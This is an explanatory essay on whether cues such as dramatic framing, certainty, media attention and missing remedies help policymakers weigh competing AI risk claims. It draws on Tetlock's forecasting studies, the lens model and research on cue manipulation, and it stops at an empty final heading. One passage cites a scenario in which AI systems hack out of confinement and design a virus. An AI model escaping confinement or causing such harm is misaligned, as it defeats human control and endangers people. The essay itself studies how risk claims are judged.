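# Can surface credibility cues help policymakers judge competing AI risk claims?

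## What does it mean to judge AI risk claims by surface cues?

A surface cue is a feature of a claim, its delivery or its reception that a person can notice without understanding the subject, such as a frightening headline or a tone of complete confidence. People rely on such cues when they cannot check for themselves a claim that experts dispute. Policymakers are now in that position with artificial intelligence. Some researchers and executives tell them that advanced AI could kill everyone within years, while others with comparable credentials call the danger imaginary. Laypeople who ask how to sort these claims tend to be told to distrust any that are dramatic, stated with certainty, popular with the media, or offered without any suggestion of what to do.

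In the autumn of 2026, the American political journalist Josh Marshall ruled out a group of sources on AI risk because of their character and style. In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published in Talking Points Memo on October 6, he gave the name "REL nexus" to rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists, three overlapping communities with a strong interest in human extinction and how to prevent it. He found their values ethically questionable and their thinking "sloppy and even juvenile". On October 8, in the site's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, he wrote that he had ruled them out but did not know who the "reliable narrators" on AI risk were. He did not treat their flaws as proof that AI is safe. In September, in *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, he had admitted that he lacked the qualifications to give definitive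 answers, and had warned readers that an absurd movement does not show that AI is fine.

A friend had sent Marshall a report on AI by the RAND Corporation, a think tank with long ties to the US government, as evidence that sober people worry too. Marshall did not follow its decision trees, though he thought its recommendations sensible. He then checked its footnotes, which led overwhelmingly to Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Toby Ord, the writers he already distrusted, and to the institutes around them. He needed no technical knowledge to see that the report was less independent of those writers than it had seemed, but the footnotes could not show whether they were right. Marshall called the result a "garbage-in, garbage-out problem", though his only basis for calling the sources garbage was his impression of the people who wrote them. Sandman (2017), a risk communication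 consultant, observes that most expert opinion is secondhand anyway, so a narrow set of sources is hardly peculiar to AI.

A policymaker who doesn't know the field well enough to judge competing AI risk claims faces what philosophers call the novice/expert problem, which is how a novice can justifiably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. A novice here is anyone who cannot judge a question from their own knowledge of the field, however able they are otherwise. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has proposed criteria for deciding, most of which require more than a glance at the claim.

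### The positions in late 2026

Marshall was writing after a month in which AI risk drew a lot of public attention. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) names two events that triggered it. One was a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other was the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade".

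Coxon holds an alarmed position, which is that advanced AI carries a serious chance of catastrophe and calls for strong measures now. eNCA's guide to the camps, *Doomers and boosters* (2026), lists others who hold this view, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. It also includes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so builds the technology he warns about. These people agree more about the danger than about what to do. In 2023, Tegmark organised a letter asking for a six-month pause, while Yudkowsky called for shutting down all large training runs and being willing to bomb data centers that broke the ban.

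At the other end, people who take the dismissive position think the chance of AI catastrophe is negligible or too speculative to act on. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls Amodei's warning nonsense, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has for years called their fears overblown. The investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks belong to a related group, the accelerationists. eNCA defines this group more by its opposition to regulation than by any estimate of the danger.

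Some skeptics have no stake in the AI boom. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI, though he does not think their work is harmless. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry has imposed the extinction story. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term began as marketing and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It would be a mistake to count Huang and Bender as supporting the same theory, because Huang supplies the chips for an AI revolution and Bender doubts that AI is a single thing.

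Some people fall between these ends, expecting large changes but doubting that they will arrive as a sudden catastrophe. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology. They expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in what the systems can do. They want serious institutional reform and a broad set of defences, of which making AI systems pursue the intended goals is only one and society's resilience is the most neglected. They chart views by how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society and how seriously the person takes the bottlenecks that slow it. Many AI executives are high on the first measure and low on the second, while Kapoor and colleagues want to be high on both.

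"Middle" is therefore a loose word for Narayanan and Kapoor's position, which is not a midpoint between two probabilities of doom. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, and rejects both utopian and dystopian pictures for treating AI as something like a separate species. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. It also explains why a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, is hard to find. Large companies occupy a different sort of middle. In eNCA's account, OpenAI speaks of AI's dangers while accelerating, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon talk about safety while keeping regulation to a minimum. These are political positions toward Washington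 and should not be read as risk estimates. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) therefore describes a range of competing voices and ideologies instead of two sides.

### The four cues

No single author seems to have set out the four cues as a list. They are a composite, and each has its own advocates.

A claim is dramatic when it describes an extreme outcome or uses the language of one. The argument for distrusting such claims starts with competition for attention. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) quotes an editor at *The Guardian* saying that AI worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as best-case ones. If frightening claims attract more readers, speakers and editors have a reason to make or publish them that has nothing to do with evidence, and the claims can spread widely on weak support. The same reasoning applies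 to utopian claims, and Sinha criticizes both the panic over rogue machine minds and an equally large utopian hype.

Sounding certain about a hard question suggests overconfidence, because the evidence seldom justifies leaving no room for being wrong. The journalist Dan Gardner, interviewed in TIME's *Q&A* on failed expert predictions, says he writes off grand pronouncements made with perfect certainty. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues are milder, advising audiences to ask what motivates a sweeping forecast made with absolute certainty.

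An expert might also sound certain to suit the audience. At a colloquium recorded in the National Academy of Sciences' *Communicating Uncertainty* (2018), the economist Charles Manski used his phrase "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on thin data and unsupported assumptions. His example is the Congressional Budget Office, which projects the cost of new laws ten years ahead as single figures with no range. Manski thinks its analysts know they should give a range, and he guesses that they leave it out partly because they doubt that members of Congress could cope with one. In such a case, a listener can't infer from the certain tone that the analysts are overconfident.

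The third cue is media attention, meaning heavy and eager coverage. Gardner explains why it might count against a claim. An economist who lists nine or ten factors pointing in different directions leaves the reporter "pulling his hair out", while a colleague with one big idea and a final answer gets the interview. Nobody checks afterwards who was right. Coverage would then favor bold claims. Gardner uses "Dr. Fox" to represent this bold type of expert. He was an actor whom researchers hired to give a lecture of confident gibberish to psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers, who were impressed.

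The last cue is lack of actionability, meaning that the claim does not say what anyone should do about the risk. The reasoning is that someone who really believed in a grave danger would have spent some time on remedies, so offering none suggests idle speculation or a wish for attention. Butterick (2026), a lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, comes close to this reasoning in *Big AI to humanity*. He criticizes science-fiction catastrophe scenarios as "primarily a vessel for fear" that show no path to realistic policy change. But he calls them "unhelpful" rather than false. He discusses one newspaper scenario in which AI systems hack their way out of confinement and design a virus, and he says the hacking is plausible and already happening. Treating lack of actionability as a reason for disbelief therefore goes a step further than he does.

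### Claim, speaker and reception

The four cues describe different things. A missing remedy is a feature of the claim itself. Drama and certainty may belong to the claim or only to its delivery. For example, "AI could cause human extinction" is dramatic even when said calmly. Media attention is part of how the claim is received, which other people control.

Press coverage can be more alarming than the research it describes, as a case from genetics shows. At the same colloquium, the entomologist Fred Gould described the coverage of two new papers on gene drives, a technique for spreading a DNA segment through a wild population. One abstract examined the risk of accidental spread and asked for open international discussion. One of the headlines that followed was *Gizmodo*'s "Genetically Engineering the Natural World, It Turns Out, Could Be a Disaster". A reader who found the research less credible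 because of that headline would have been judging it by an editor's wording. Gould still held the researchers partly responsible, because he thought apocalyptic talk about gene drives was a major reason the papers became news.

Marshall began with the speaker, but none of the four cues concerns the speaker. Advice to consider who is making a claim has been around for some time. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) tells readers to make sense of the AI camps by asking who is speaking and in what vocabulary, since one faction talks of safety, another of ethics, and others of security or economics. Reputation can also count in a speaker's favour. In *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Marshall recommends the AI critic Gary Marcus as highly respected. Commercial motive is another speaker cue, and the camps constantly accuse each other of it.

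### Two earlier lists

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues come closest to giving policymakers a handbook of surface cues. They adopt a definition of technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. They then list signs that a technopanic mentality has influenced a piece of writing: quasi-religious talk of godlike powers or end times; repeated allusions to films such as *The Terminator*, followed by sympathy for violence or uprisings against the technology; calls for sweeping controls; and silence about the trade-offs of those controls. They also say that calling a reaction a technopanic does not make the technology harmless, and that many critics of AI argue levelheadedly.

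Weiss-Blatt and colleagues plainly include drama on their list. Their third sign conflicts with the actionability cue, because a bold remedy counts against a warning under the sign, while a missing remedy counts against it under the cue. A warner could satisfy both only by proposing a moderate remedy. Still, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also complain that people who want to confine advanced AI to one guarded facility never explain how they would persuade China to join, which is an objection that the proposal isn't actionable in the ordinary sense.

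Their advice to policymakers is to recognise when they are in a panic, base decisions on actual harms instead of hypothetical ones, and educate the public about the technology. The second recommendation is much stronger than a cue, which only lowers confidence in a claim. Policymakers who consider only harms that have already happened would have to reject every warning of a first catastrophe, however good the evidence for it.

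David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who takes the danger seriously, drew up his list in 2019 to understand why colleagues would not seriously consider the case for existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He argued that the case fails eight rules of thumb that usually serve people well, so its proponents resemble flat-earthers at first glance.

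| Krueger's heuristic | What it looks at | Nearest of the four cues |
|---|---|---|
| Only outsiders voice the concern | Speaker | None |
| Alarm about new technology has a poor record | Similar past claims | None |
| No concrete account of how it would happen | Claim | None |
| It comes straight out of science fiction | Origin of the claim | Drama |
| No one can test it empirically | Claim | None |
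| It is just too extreme | Claim | Drama |
| It does not fit my experience of AI systems | The listener's own knowledge | None |
| It is too far off to work on now | Claim | Lack of actionability, in part |

Krueger's list overlaps little with the surface cues. It omits certainty and media attention, and several of its eight items are not surface cues. One requires experience training AI systems. Another requires judging whether an account of how a disaster would unfold is concrete or merely detailed, which a novice cannot easily do. The list describes how experts in a neighbouring specialty screen a claim, so a legislator would need some of the knowledge they lack in order to use it.

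Krueger thought that many of these reactions rested on misunderstandings, especially the first, since a number of experts had voiced the concern. Readers objected that he had written some of the heuristics as strawmen, and one who worked on AI safety found the tone alienating. Another agreed with the rule about testing to the extent that research is hard to do well without quick feedback, which had kept the commenter out of the field for years. But the commenter argued that trusting only claims that someone has verified doesn't work when a person must act before the result comes in.

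*Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Alexander, 2022) describes the same weakness. A rule such as "a new technology won't change everything" is right nearly every time. An expert who only repeats it will have an excellent record but add nothing, because the expert's job is to spot the exceptions, which are often the cases that matter most. Krueger's heuristics may be as accurate as he says and still be poor guides to whether a particular AI risk claim is an exception.

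### What makes a claim sound

A claim is sound if the evidence and reasoning available when it was made support it well. Policymakers need to know how sound a claim is because they have to decide before events show whether it is right. In *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff argues that expert knowledge is of little practical use to people who cannot tell how sound it is, and can do harm if it makes them overconfident.

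A forecast can be well reasoned and still turn out false, or turn out true despite poor reasoning. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that human life, and perhaps all life on Earth, would end before the century was out unless the world united under a single government with a monopoly of the major weapons. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues retell the episode as a warning against extreme remedies. No world government came, and humanity survived, so the forecast was false as he stated it. But survival does little to show whether he had good grounds for serious worry in 1951. Suppose a more careful expert had put the chance of annihilation by 2000 at one in ten. If that figure was right, humanity would survive nine times in ten, and if there was no danger, it would survive every time. Survival was the likely outcome on either view. Conversely, someone who dismissed the danger in 1951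 on the grounds that statesmen are always sensible would have turned out right, but for a bad reason.

Researchers can seldom measure directly how sound a claim is, so they usually check whether a forecast came true or whether a finding held up when others repeated the study. Over hundreds of claims, good and bad luck largely cancel out. This method fails for a single warning of extinction, because nobody would survive to record that it came true and one outcome is too few to average out luck.

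## How can we test whether a cue works?

Given enough claims that have already turned out right or wrong, we can test a cue by counting how often it appears in each group. A cue is evidence against a claim only if it appears more often in wrong claims than in right ones. If nine in ten wrong warnings about new technologies were dramatic, but so were nine in ten right ones, a listener would learn nothing from the drama. People who recommend a cue tend to give examples of wrong claims that had it, but the test also requires counting how often right claims had it.

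The likelihood ratio is the share of unsound claims that carry the cue, divided by the share of sound claims that carry it. A ratio of 1 means the cue is worthless, and a ratio below 1 means it counts in the claim's favour.

### A worked example

If 50 of 100 claims are unsound, and a cue appears on 30 of the unsound claims and 20 of the sound ones, the cue's likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5. Of the 50 claims that carry the cue, 30 are unsound, so a listener who notices it should raise their estimate of the chance that the claim is unsound from 50% to 60%.

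Odds give the same answer and are easier to use with several cues. The odds that a claim is unsound are the chance that it is unsound divided by the chance that it is sound. Each cue multiplies them:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio

Here the cue raises the odds that a claim is unsound from 1:1 to 1.5:1, which is a 60% chance. A missing cue is also evidence. The cue appears to be absent from 20 of the unsound claims and 30 of the sound ones, so a claim without it has a 40% chance of being unsound.

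Now suppose there are four cues of this strength and they are independent, meaning that among sound claims, and likewise among unsound ones, the presence of one cue doesn't make another more likely. A claim with all four has a combined ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 5.1, and about an 84% chance of being unsound, but only about eight of the 100 claims have all four. Most have a mixture, and a claim with two cues present and two missing has a 50% chance of being unsound. Someone who called a claim unsound when it had three or four cues, called it sound when it had one or none, and guessed at random on the rest would be right about 65% of the time, compared with 60% using a single cue.

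If the four cues always appear together, noticing the other three after the first adds no information. The same 30 unsound and 20 sound claims have all four, so the chance that such a claim is unsound stays at 60%. A listener who multiplied the ratios anyway would wrongly put that chance at 84%.

The answer also depends on the base rate, the share of claims of a given kind that are sound before anyone considers a cue.

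| Base rate (share sound) | Chance a claim is unsound, given one cue | Chance, given four independent cues |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 36% |
| 50% | 60% | 84% |
| 10% | 93% | 98% |

If most claims are sound, even a claim with all four cues is probably sound. If most are unsound, the cues add little, because a listener who is 93% confident that a claim is unsound after seeing one cue was already 90% confident. There is no agreed base rate for AI risk claims, and any estimate depends on whether they are grouped with past alarms about new technology, warnings from a technology's own inventors, or predictions of human extinction. Krueger's rule that such alarms have a poor record is an argument about the base rate. He calls his heuristics "powerful and accurate", but he doesn't report how many claims they sorted correctly.

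A probability doesn't settle what to do, either, since wrongly ignoring a warning and wrongly heeding one have different costs.

### Why the four cues probably overlap

The best evidence that drama attracts readers, and so coverage, comes from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same story on randomly chosen visitors. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These effects are small, since one more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. The trials are also only indirect evidence about coverage, because they measured how readers responded to different wordings of one story, rather than how editors choose between a frightening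 AI researcher and a dull one.

The link between coverage and certainty is less well supported. Gardner's account of the reporter who prefers an economist with one big idea makes it plausible, and older studies found that journalists strip the caveats from scientific findings. But *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) matched 6,586 findings in paper abstracts with the same findings in news stories and used a language model trained on human ratings to score how certain each version sounded. The news versions sounded less certain on average, perhaps because journalists replaced exact figures with words such as "roughly". This weakens the idea that reporters inflate certainty when they write, but it mostly doesn't affect Gardner's complaint, which is about which experts reporters choose to call.

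Headlines have little room for remedies, as Gould's gene-drive example showed, so lack of actionability may come along with the other cues.

So a policymaker who meets an AI warning in the press may be seeing several cues that are all there because someone judged the warning newsworthy. Nobody has measured how strongly the four cues are correlated in AI claims. If they amounted to two independent cues of the strength in the example, the chance that a claim with all four is unsound would be 69%, which is closer to the single-cue figure than to 84%.

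### The lens model

How well a cue predicts the truth can differ from how much it influences people. The psychologist Egon Brunswik separated these two relationships in his lens model, in which a person cannot see the fact in question and has to infer it from a set of cues, which act as the lens. Brunswik called the correlation between each cue and the truth the cue's ecological validity. The correlation between each cue and the person's judgement shows how heavily the person relies on that cue.

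Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, illustrate the model with a study of cancer. Pathologists looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and judged how severe each case was, and the researcher compared their judgements with how long the patients lived. For three pathologists and 193 slides the correlation was −0.001, so the judgements were useless as predictions of survival. That figure alone can't show whether the slides held no useful information or the pathologists misread them. The lens model equation pulls these explanations apart. Without a term that is usually small, it is:

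r = G × R<sub>e</sub> × R<sub>s</sub>

Here r is the correlation between the judgements and the truth. R<sub>e</sub> is how well all the cues together predict the truth, R<sub>s</sub> is how consistently the judge uses them, and G is how well the judge's weighting of the cues matches the best weighting. A perfect judge has a G and an R<sub>s</sub> of 1, so R<sub>e</sub> is the highest r that the cues allow. In the worked example, a single cue has a correlation of 0.2 with unsoundness, and four independent cues together reach about 0.38. Training policymakers to apply those four cues more carefully could not raise r above that figure.

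The behavioural cues to lying seem to be weak. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports four meta-analyses, the first covering 66 cues. People tended to suspect speakers who seemed incompetent or ambivalent, and the cues they relied on largely matched those that went with actual lying. They still detected lies poorly because liars and truth-tellers behave too much alike. The paper concludes that widening the difference in their behaviour would help more than teaching people which cues are valid. For a policymaker, the equivalent would be to ask experts questions that people with sound and unsound claims would answer differently.

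People can also fail because they rely on the wrong cues. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 participants to tell AI-written self-descriptions from human ones in job, dating and home-rental profiles. Participants were right 50 to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Repetitive text was a fairly good sign of AI writing, but they gave it little weight. They took grammatical errors as a sign of AI writing, though errors were more common in human writing. A simple rule that used only other readers' reports of nonsense and repetition was right 58.8% of the time. The study used language models from 2022, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI text today, but it shows that people ignored some of the useful information they had.

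Advice to distrust claims that sound dramatic or certain would change how much policymakers rely on those cues. It would improve their judgement only if the cues helped predict which claims are accurate.

### Nobody has done the count for AI risk

No published study appears to have tested whether any of the four cues separates sound AI risk claims from unsound ones. Experiments on AI messages usually measure persuasion. For example, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* reports a survey experiment from 2026 in which participants gave their views on AI before and after reading a packet of material. One group read "Doomsday" articles about severe, large-scale risks. The design can show whether such articles change people's minds, but not whether the articles are right.

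An older study came closer, though it looked at the speaker's expertise and not at any of the four cues. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and concluded in 2012 that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces this conclusion to a spreadsheet error. The public data had no column for expertise, and the column Armstrong and Sotala mistook for it recorded one of the methods people used to make their predictions. Armstrong and Sotala both agree that this was a mistake.

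To detect a difference as small as the one in the worked example by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need roughly 200 claims, half sound and half unsound. Short-range predictions about AI could supply that many, and researchers have scored many of them, but predictions of extinction could not. A researcher could test the cues on short-range predictions, but the result might not hold for predictions of extinction, because the two kinds of claim may differ in the features that matter. For example, a forecast of next year's benchmark scores is seldom dramatic.

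The remaining evidence has to come from other fields, such as Philip Tetlock's scoring of political experts or attempts to repeat surprising experiments. Kaufmann and colleagues give a reason to be careful with it. Across the 31 studies they collected, the correlation between people's judgements and the truth ranged from about zero to 0.98. Even within business, it was 0.75 for managers and sales staff predicting the advertising sales of *Time* magazine, but only 0.12 for professional analysts predicting returns on securities. If accuracy differs that much between two kinds of business forecast, we can't assume that a likelihood ratio from politics or psychology applies to AI.

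Fields may also differ in how they measure truth. Some of the studies in that collection compared doctors' judgements with another doctor's opinion, so they measured agreement rather than accuracy. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* has a similar limit. It found that abstracts in lower-impact journals sounded the most certain, but this is weak support for distrusting certainty because a journal's prestige is a poor measure of whether a finding is sound. Evidence from other fields is most useful when the reason for the result should also apply to AI. If people in general are overconfident on hard questions, AI researchers probably are too. A figure that depends on one website's headlines is much less useful.

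### When speakers learn the cues

A measured ratio could change once speakers learn that policymakers are using the cue. In the worked example, suppose half of the people who make unsound claims with the cue learn to hide it, while those who make sound claims don't change how they speak. The cue now appears on 15 unsound claims and 20 sound ones. The ratio falls to 0.75, and a listener who still distrusts claims with the cue will be wrong about them more often than right. If half of each group hid the cue, the ratio would stay at 1.5, but only 25 claims would carry it.

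People adjust what others can observe about them. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes a census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. On a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16% to appear less wealthy. A calm tone is easier to fake than not owning a television. Jakesch and colleagues tested the imitation of cues by selecting AI-written profiles for the features that participants associated with human writers. Participants judged these profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles that humans had written. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) points out that guidelines for spotting fake reviews can also serve as instructions for writing more convincing fakes, though it found little direct evidence that anyone had used them this way.

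In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), the philosopher Neil Levy describes how climate-change deniers imitated a whole institution. They set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change", whose reports copied the format and section headings of the real panel's. He argues that such imitation also harms honest experts, because people who know it is common have reason to trust those experts less.

Advocates who are alarmed about AI openly discuss how to present their case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a Bay Area gathering with a panel on how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes her work for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants stricter rules for advanced AI. She found that saying "AI poses an extinction risk" on her own authority invited doubt, so she opened with a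 2023 statement to that effect and its famous signatories. She also brought press articles, which parliamentarians often asked to keep. She keeps about 80% of her pitch the same, varies the rest, and refines it according to what listeners respond to. One in three of the lawmakers she met publicly backed the campaign. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much her presentation contributed, but media attention seems to have counted in a claim's favour with these listeners.

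Other advocates soften their message. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, complains that people who believe AI could kill everyone water this down for politicians. At one dinner with an elected official, the boldest claim the other guests would make was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity and that this could begin within three years. Anyone who judged the guests by their moderate tone would have misread their beliefs. MIRI advises speaking bluntly, so two people with the same evidence and fears could sound quite different depending on whose advice they took.

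Keeping the cues secret would not solve the problem for long. *Strategic Classification* (2015) notes that outsiders can often work out a hidden rule from the decisions it produces, and lobbyists who meet the same legislators every month are well placed to do so. In Frankel and Kartik's model in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), information that people can manipulate becomes less informative the more heavily decisions depend on it, so the decision-maker does best to commit in advance to giving it less weight than it seems to deserve. If a cue's ratio were ever measured, a policymaker following this approach would let the cue lower confidence in an AI risk claim by less than that ratio would justify.

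## Are experts who sound certain more often wrong?

Of the four cues, certainty is the one researchers have come closest to testing against a count of right and wrong claims. Most of the case for distrusting it comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected political experts' forecasts for nearly twenty years and checked them against what happened. His data support a narrower rule than "Ignore confident forecasters", the heading that opens the summary of his 2007 talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*.

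### Tetlock's study

Tetlock reported his results in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people whose work involved forecasting, among them economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and promised them anonymity so that they would take part. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, describes the questions. Each offered three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. One question might ask whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Another might ask whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The experts made about 28,000 forecasts. (A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's 2015 sequel, gives the figure as 82,361, probably because each forecast contained three probabilities.)

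Tetlock scored the experts on calibration, which measures how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Events an expert rates at 10% should happen about one time in ten. He also scored them on discrimination, which rewards giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Someone who rates every outcome at one in three may be well calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all. Tetlock called this baseline strategy the chimp, after a chimpanzee throwing darts. He also compared the experts with simple rules, such as predicting that a recent trend will continue, and with statistical models that forecast a quantity from its past values and those of related quantities.

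Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists the results on a single scale, where higher is better. The list includes two groups of experts, foxes and hedgehogs, whom Tetlock distinguished by how they think.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Rules that match the frequencies of the recent past | −0.045 and −0.025 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Chimp | −0.01 |
| All experts, on average | 0.00 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
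| Rules that extend the recent trend | 0.025 and 0.035 |
| Statistical models | 0.07 |

The average expert did barely better than random guessing and worse than simple rules that extrapolated past trends. Even the best human forecasters struggled to predict more than 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the statistical models explained 47% on average.

The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. According to the review of *Superforecasting*, about 73% of their "sure things" happened, as did about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance. A listener should have discounted their certainty heavily, but the gap between those two rates shows that their certain statements were still quite informative. If the interview figure is right, events these experts called certain were only slightly more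 likely to happen than events they were 90% sure of.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Thinking style affected accuracy, but degrees, years of experience and access to classified information made almost no difference. Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs and foxes, labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain events with a single grand idea and extend it to new subjects. Foxes combine ideas from many sources and doubt their own ability to predict. As the table shows, hedgehogs did worse than the chimp. The best foxes' forecasts explained 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%, though comparing the best of one group with the worst of the other exaggerates the usual gap.

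Hedgehogs did worse in their own specialty than outside it, while foxes did better in theirs. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) add in *Forecasting Tournaments* that experts with a strong wish for definite answers, or a high "need for closure", were especially likely to overrate their longer-range forecasts within their own field. An AI researcher's prediction about superintelligence is also a longer-range forecast within the researcher's own field.

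The two groups also talk differently. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock report that hedgehogs were far more likely to call something "certain" or "impossible" and preferred "moreover" to "however", while foxes were happy to say "maybe". This links Tetlock's results to the certainty cue only indirectly, because he sorted the experts with a questionnaire about how they think. Overcoming Bias' *Quiz* reproduces its thirteen items, which cover, for example, whether politics is more like a cloud or a clock and whether the person dislikes questions with many possible answers. Only one item is about the person's own confidence (in making important decisions), and it counts for 4 of the 54 possible points.

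Tetlock scored experts' accuracy using the probabilities they stated, which are also different from a confident tone. A person can say "sixty percent" forcefully, or hesitate before writing down 100%. A policymaker who distrusts a forecast because the expert sounds firm is guessing both that the expert thinks like a hedgehog and that this forecast is as poor as the average hedgehog's.

Foxes did worse than other experts at giving consistent probabilities to detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked experts to split a question, such as whether Canada would break up, into many scenarios and give each a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 for foxes. Experts in AI risk also argue over detailed scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, and a speaker's modest tone would not reveal this mistake.

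### The result on fame

Better-known experts did somewhat worse. Overcoming Bias calls this a "mild negative correlation" and groups it with background factors that produced no statistically significant correlations. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) makes the result sound stronger than it was by calling fame the "one consistent differentiator" Tetlock found, and Marquette University Law School describes it in much the same way. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock as saying that experts in demand were "more overconfident" than obscure colleagues, which doesn't mean they were usually wrong.

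Tetlock, like Gardner, explains this pattern by arguing that the media select for confidence. The pattern may not hold everywhere. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, graded 60 stock-market forecasters and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between accuracy and attention. Even if the pattern does hold for AI, it would be hard to use in that dispute, because Hinton and LeCun disagree and are both famous.

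### What the test was fair to

The economist John Cochrane objected that Tetlock had asked hedgehogs the wrong questions. He argued that nobody can predict what the economy will do, but a hedgehog with a good theory can predict what it will do if the government passes a large stimulus. In Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs*, the economist Robin Hanson grants that Tetlock's data are "hardly universal" and leave room for this defence, but he is suspicious that Cochrane showed no interest in helping to test it. A test would need an even larger study than Tetlock's, because researchers could score only the conditional forecasts whose conditions came true.

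Gardner and Tetlock reply in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that if such a forecast fails, the expert can excuse it by saying that the government never adopted quite the policy they had in mind. They also doubt that hedgehogs would do better, because experts tend to be less accurate when judging more complicated combinations of events.

This dispute matters for AI because some of the most confident warnings are conditional. Yudkowsky's warning describes what would happen if someone built a sufficiently powerful AI, so nobody can check it until someone does. Tetlock's results are therefore better evidence about confident predictions of when superintelligence will arrive than about confident predictions of what it would do.

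Bryan Caplan, another economist, argues at Econlib (2005) that because Tetlock avoided questions experts would have found dumb, he showed that experts are overconfident about disputed questions, but not necessarily about their settled findings. Caplan adds at Econlib (2007) that the answer options were all sensible, so the chimp couldn't make absurd guesses. In the book's one major comparison with laypeople, Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts and worse than the chimp. A novice who discounts a confident expert's view therefore has no reason to replace it with their own hunch.

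Hedgehogs do get some of the most surprising forecasts right. According to the summary of Tetlock's talk, they predicted the civil war in Yugoslavia and the collapse of the internet bubble, but they also wrongly predicted a global depression and nuclear attacks by developing nations. Gardner and Tetlock say that whether the hits are worth the false alarms is a value judgement. A policymaker who thinks missing a real extinction risk would do far more harm than a false alarm could reasonably listen to a forecaster with a mediocre average score.

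### Where confidence tracks accuracy

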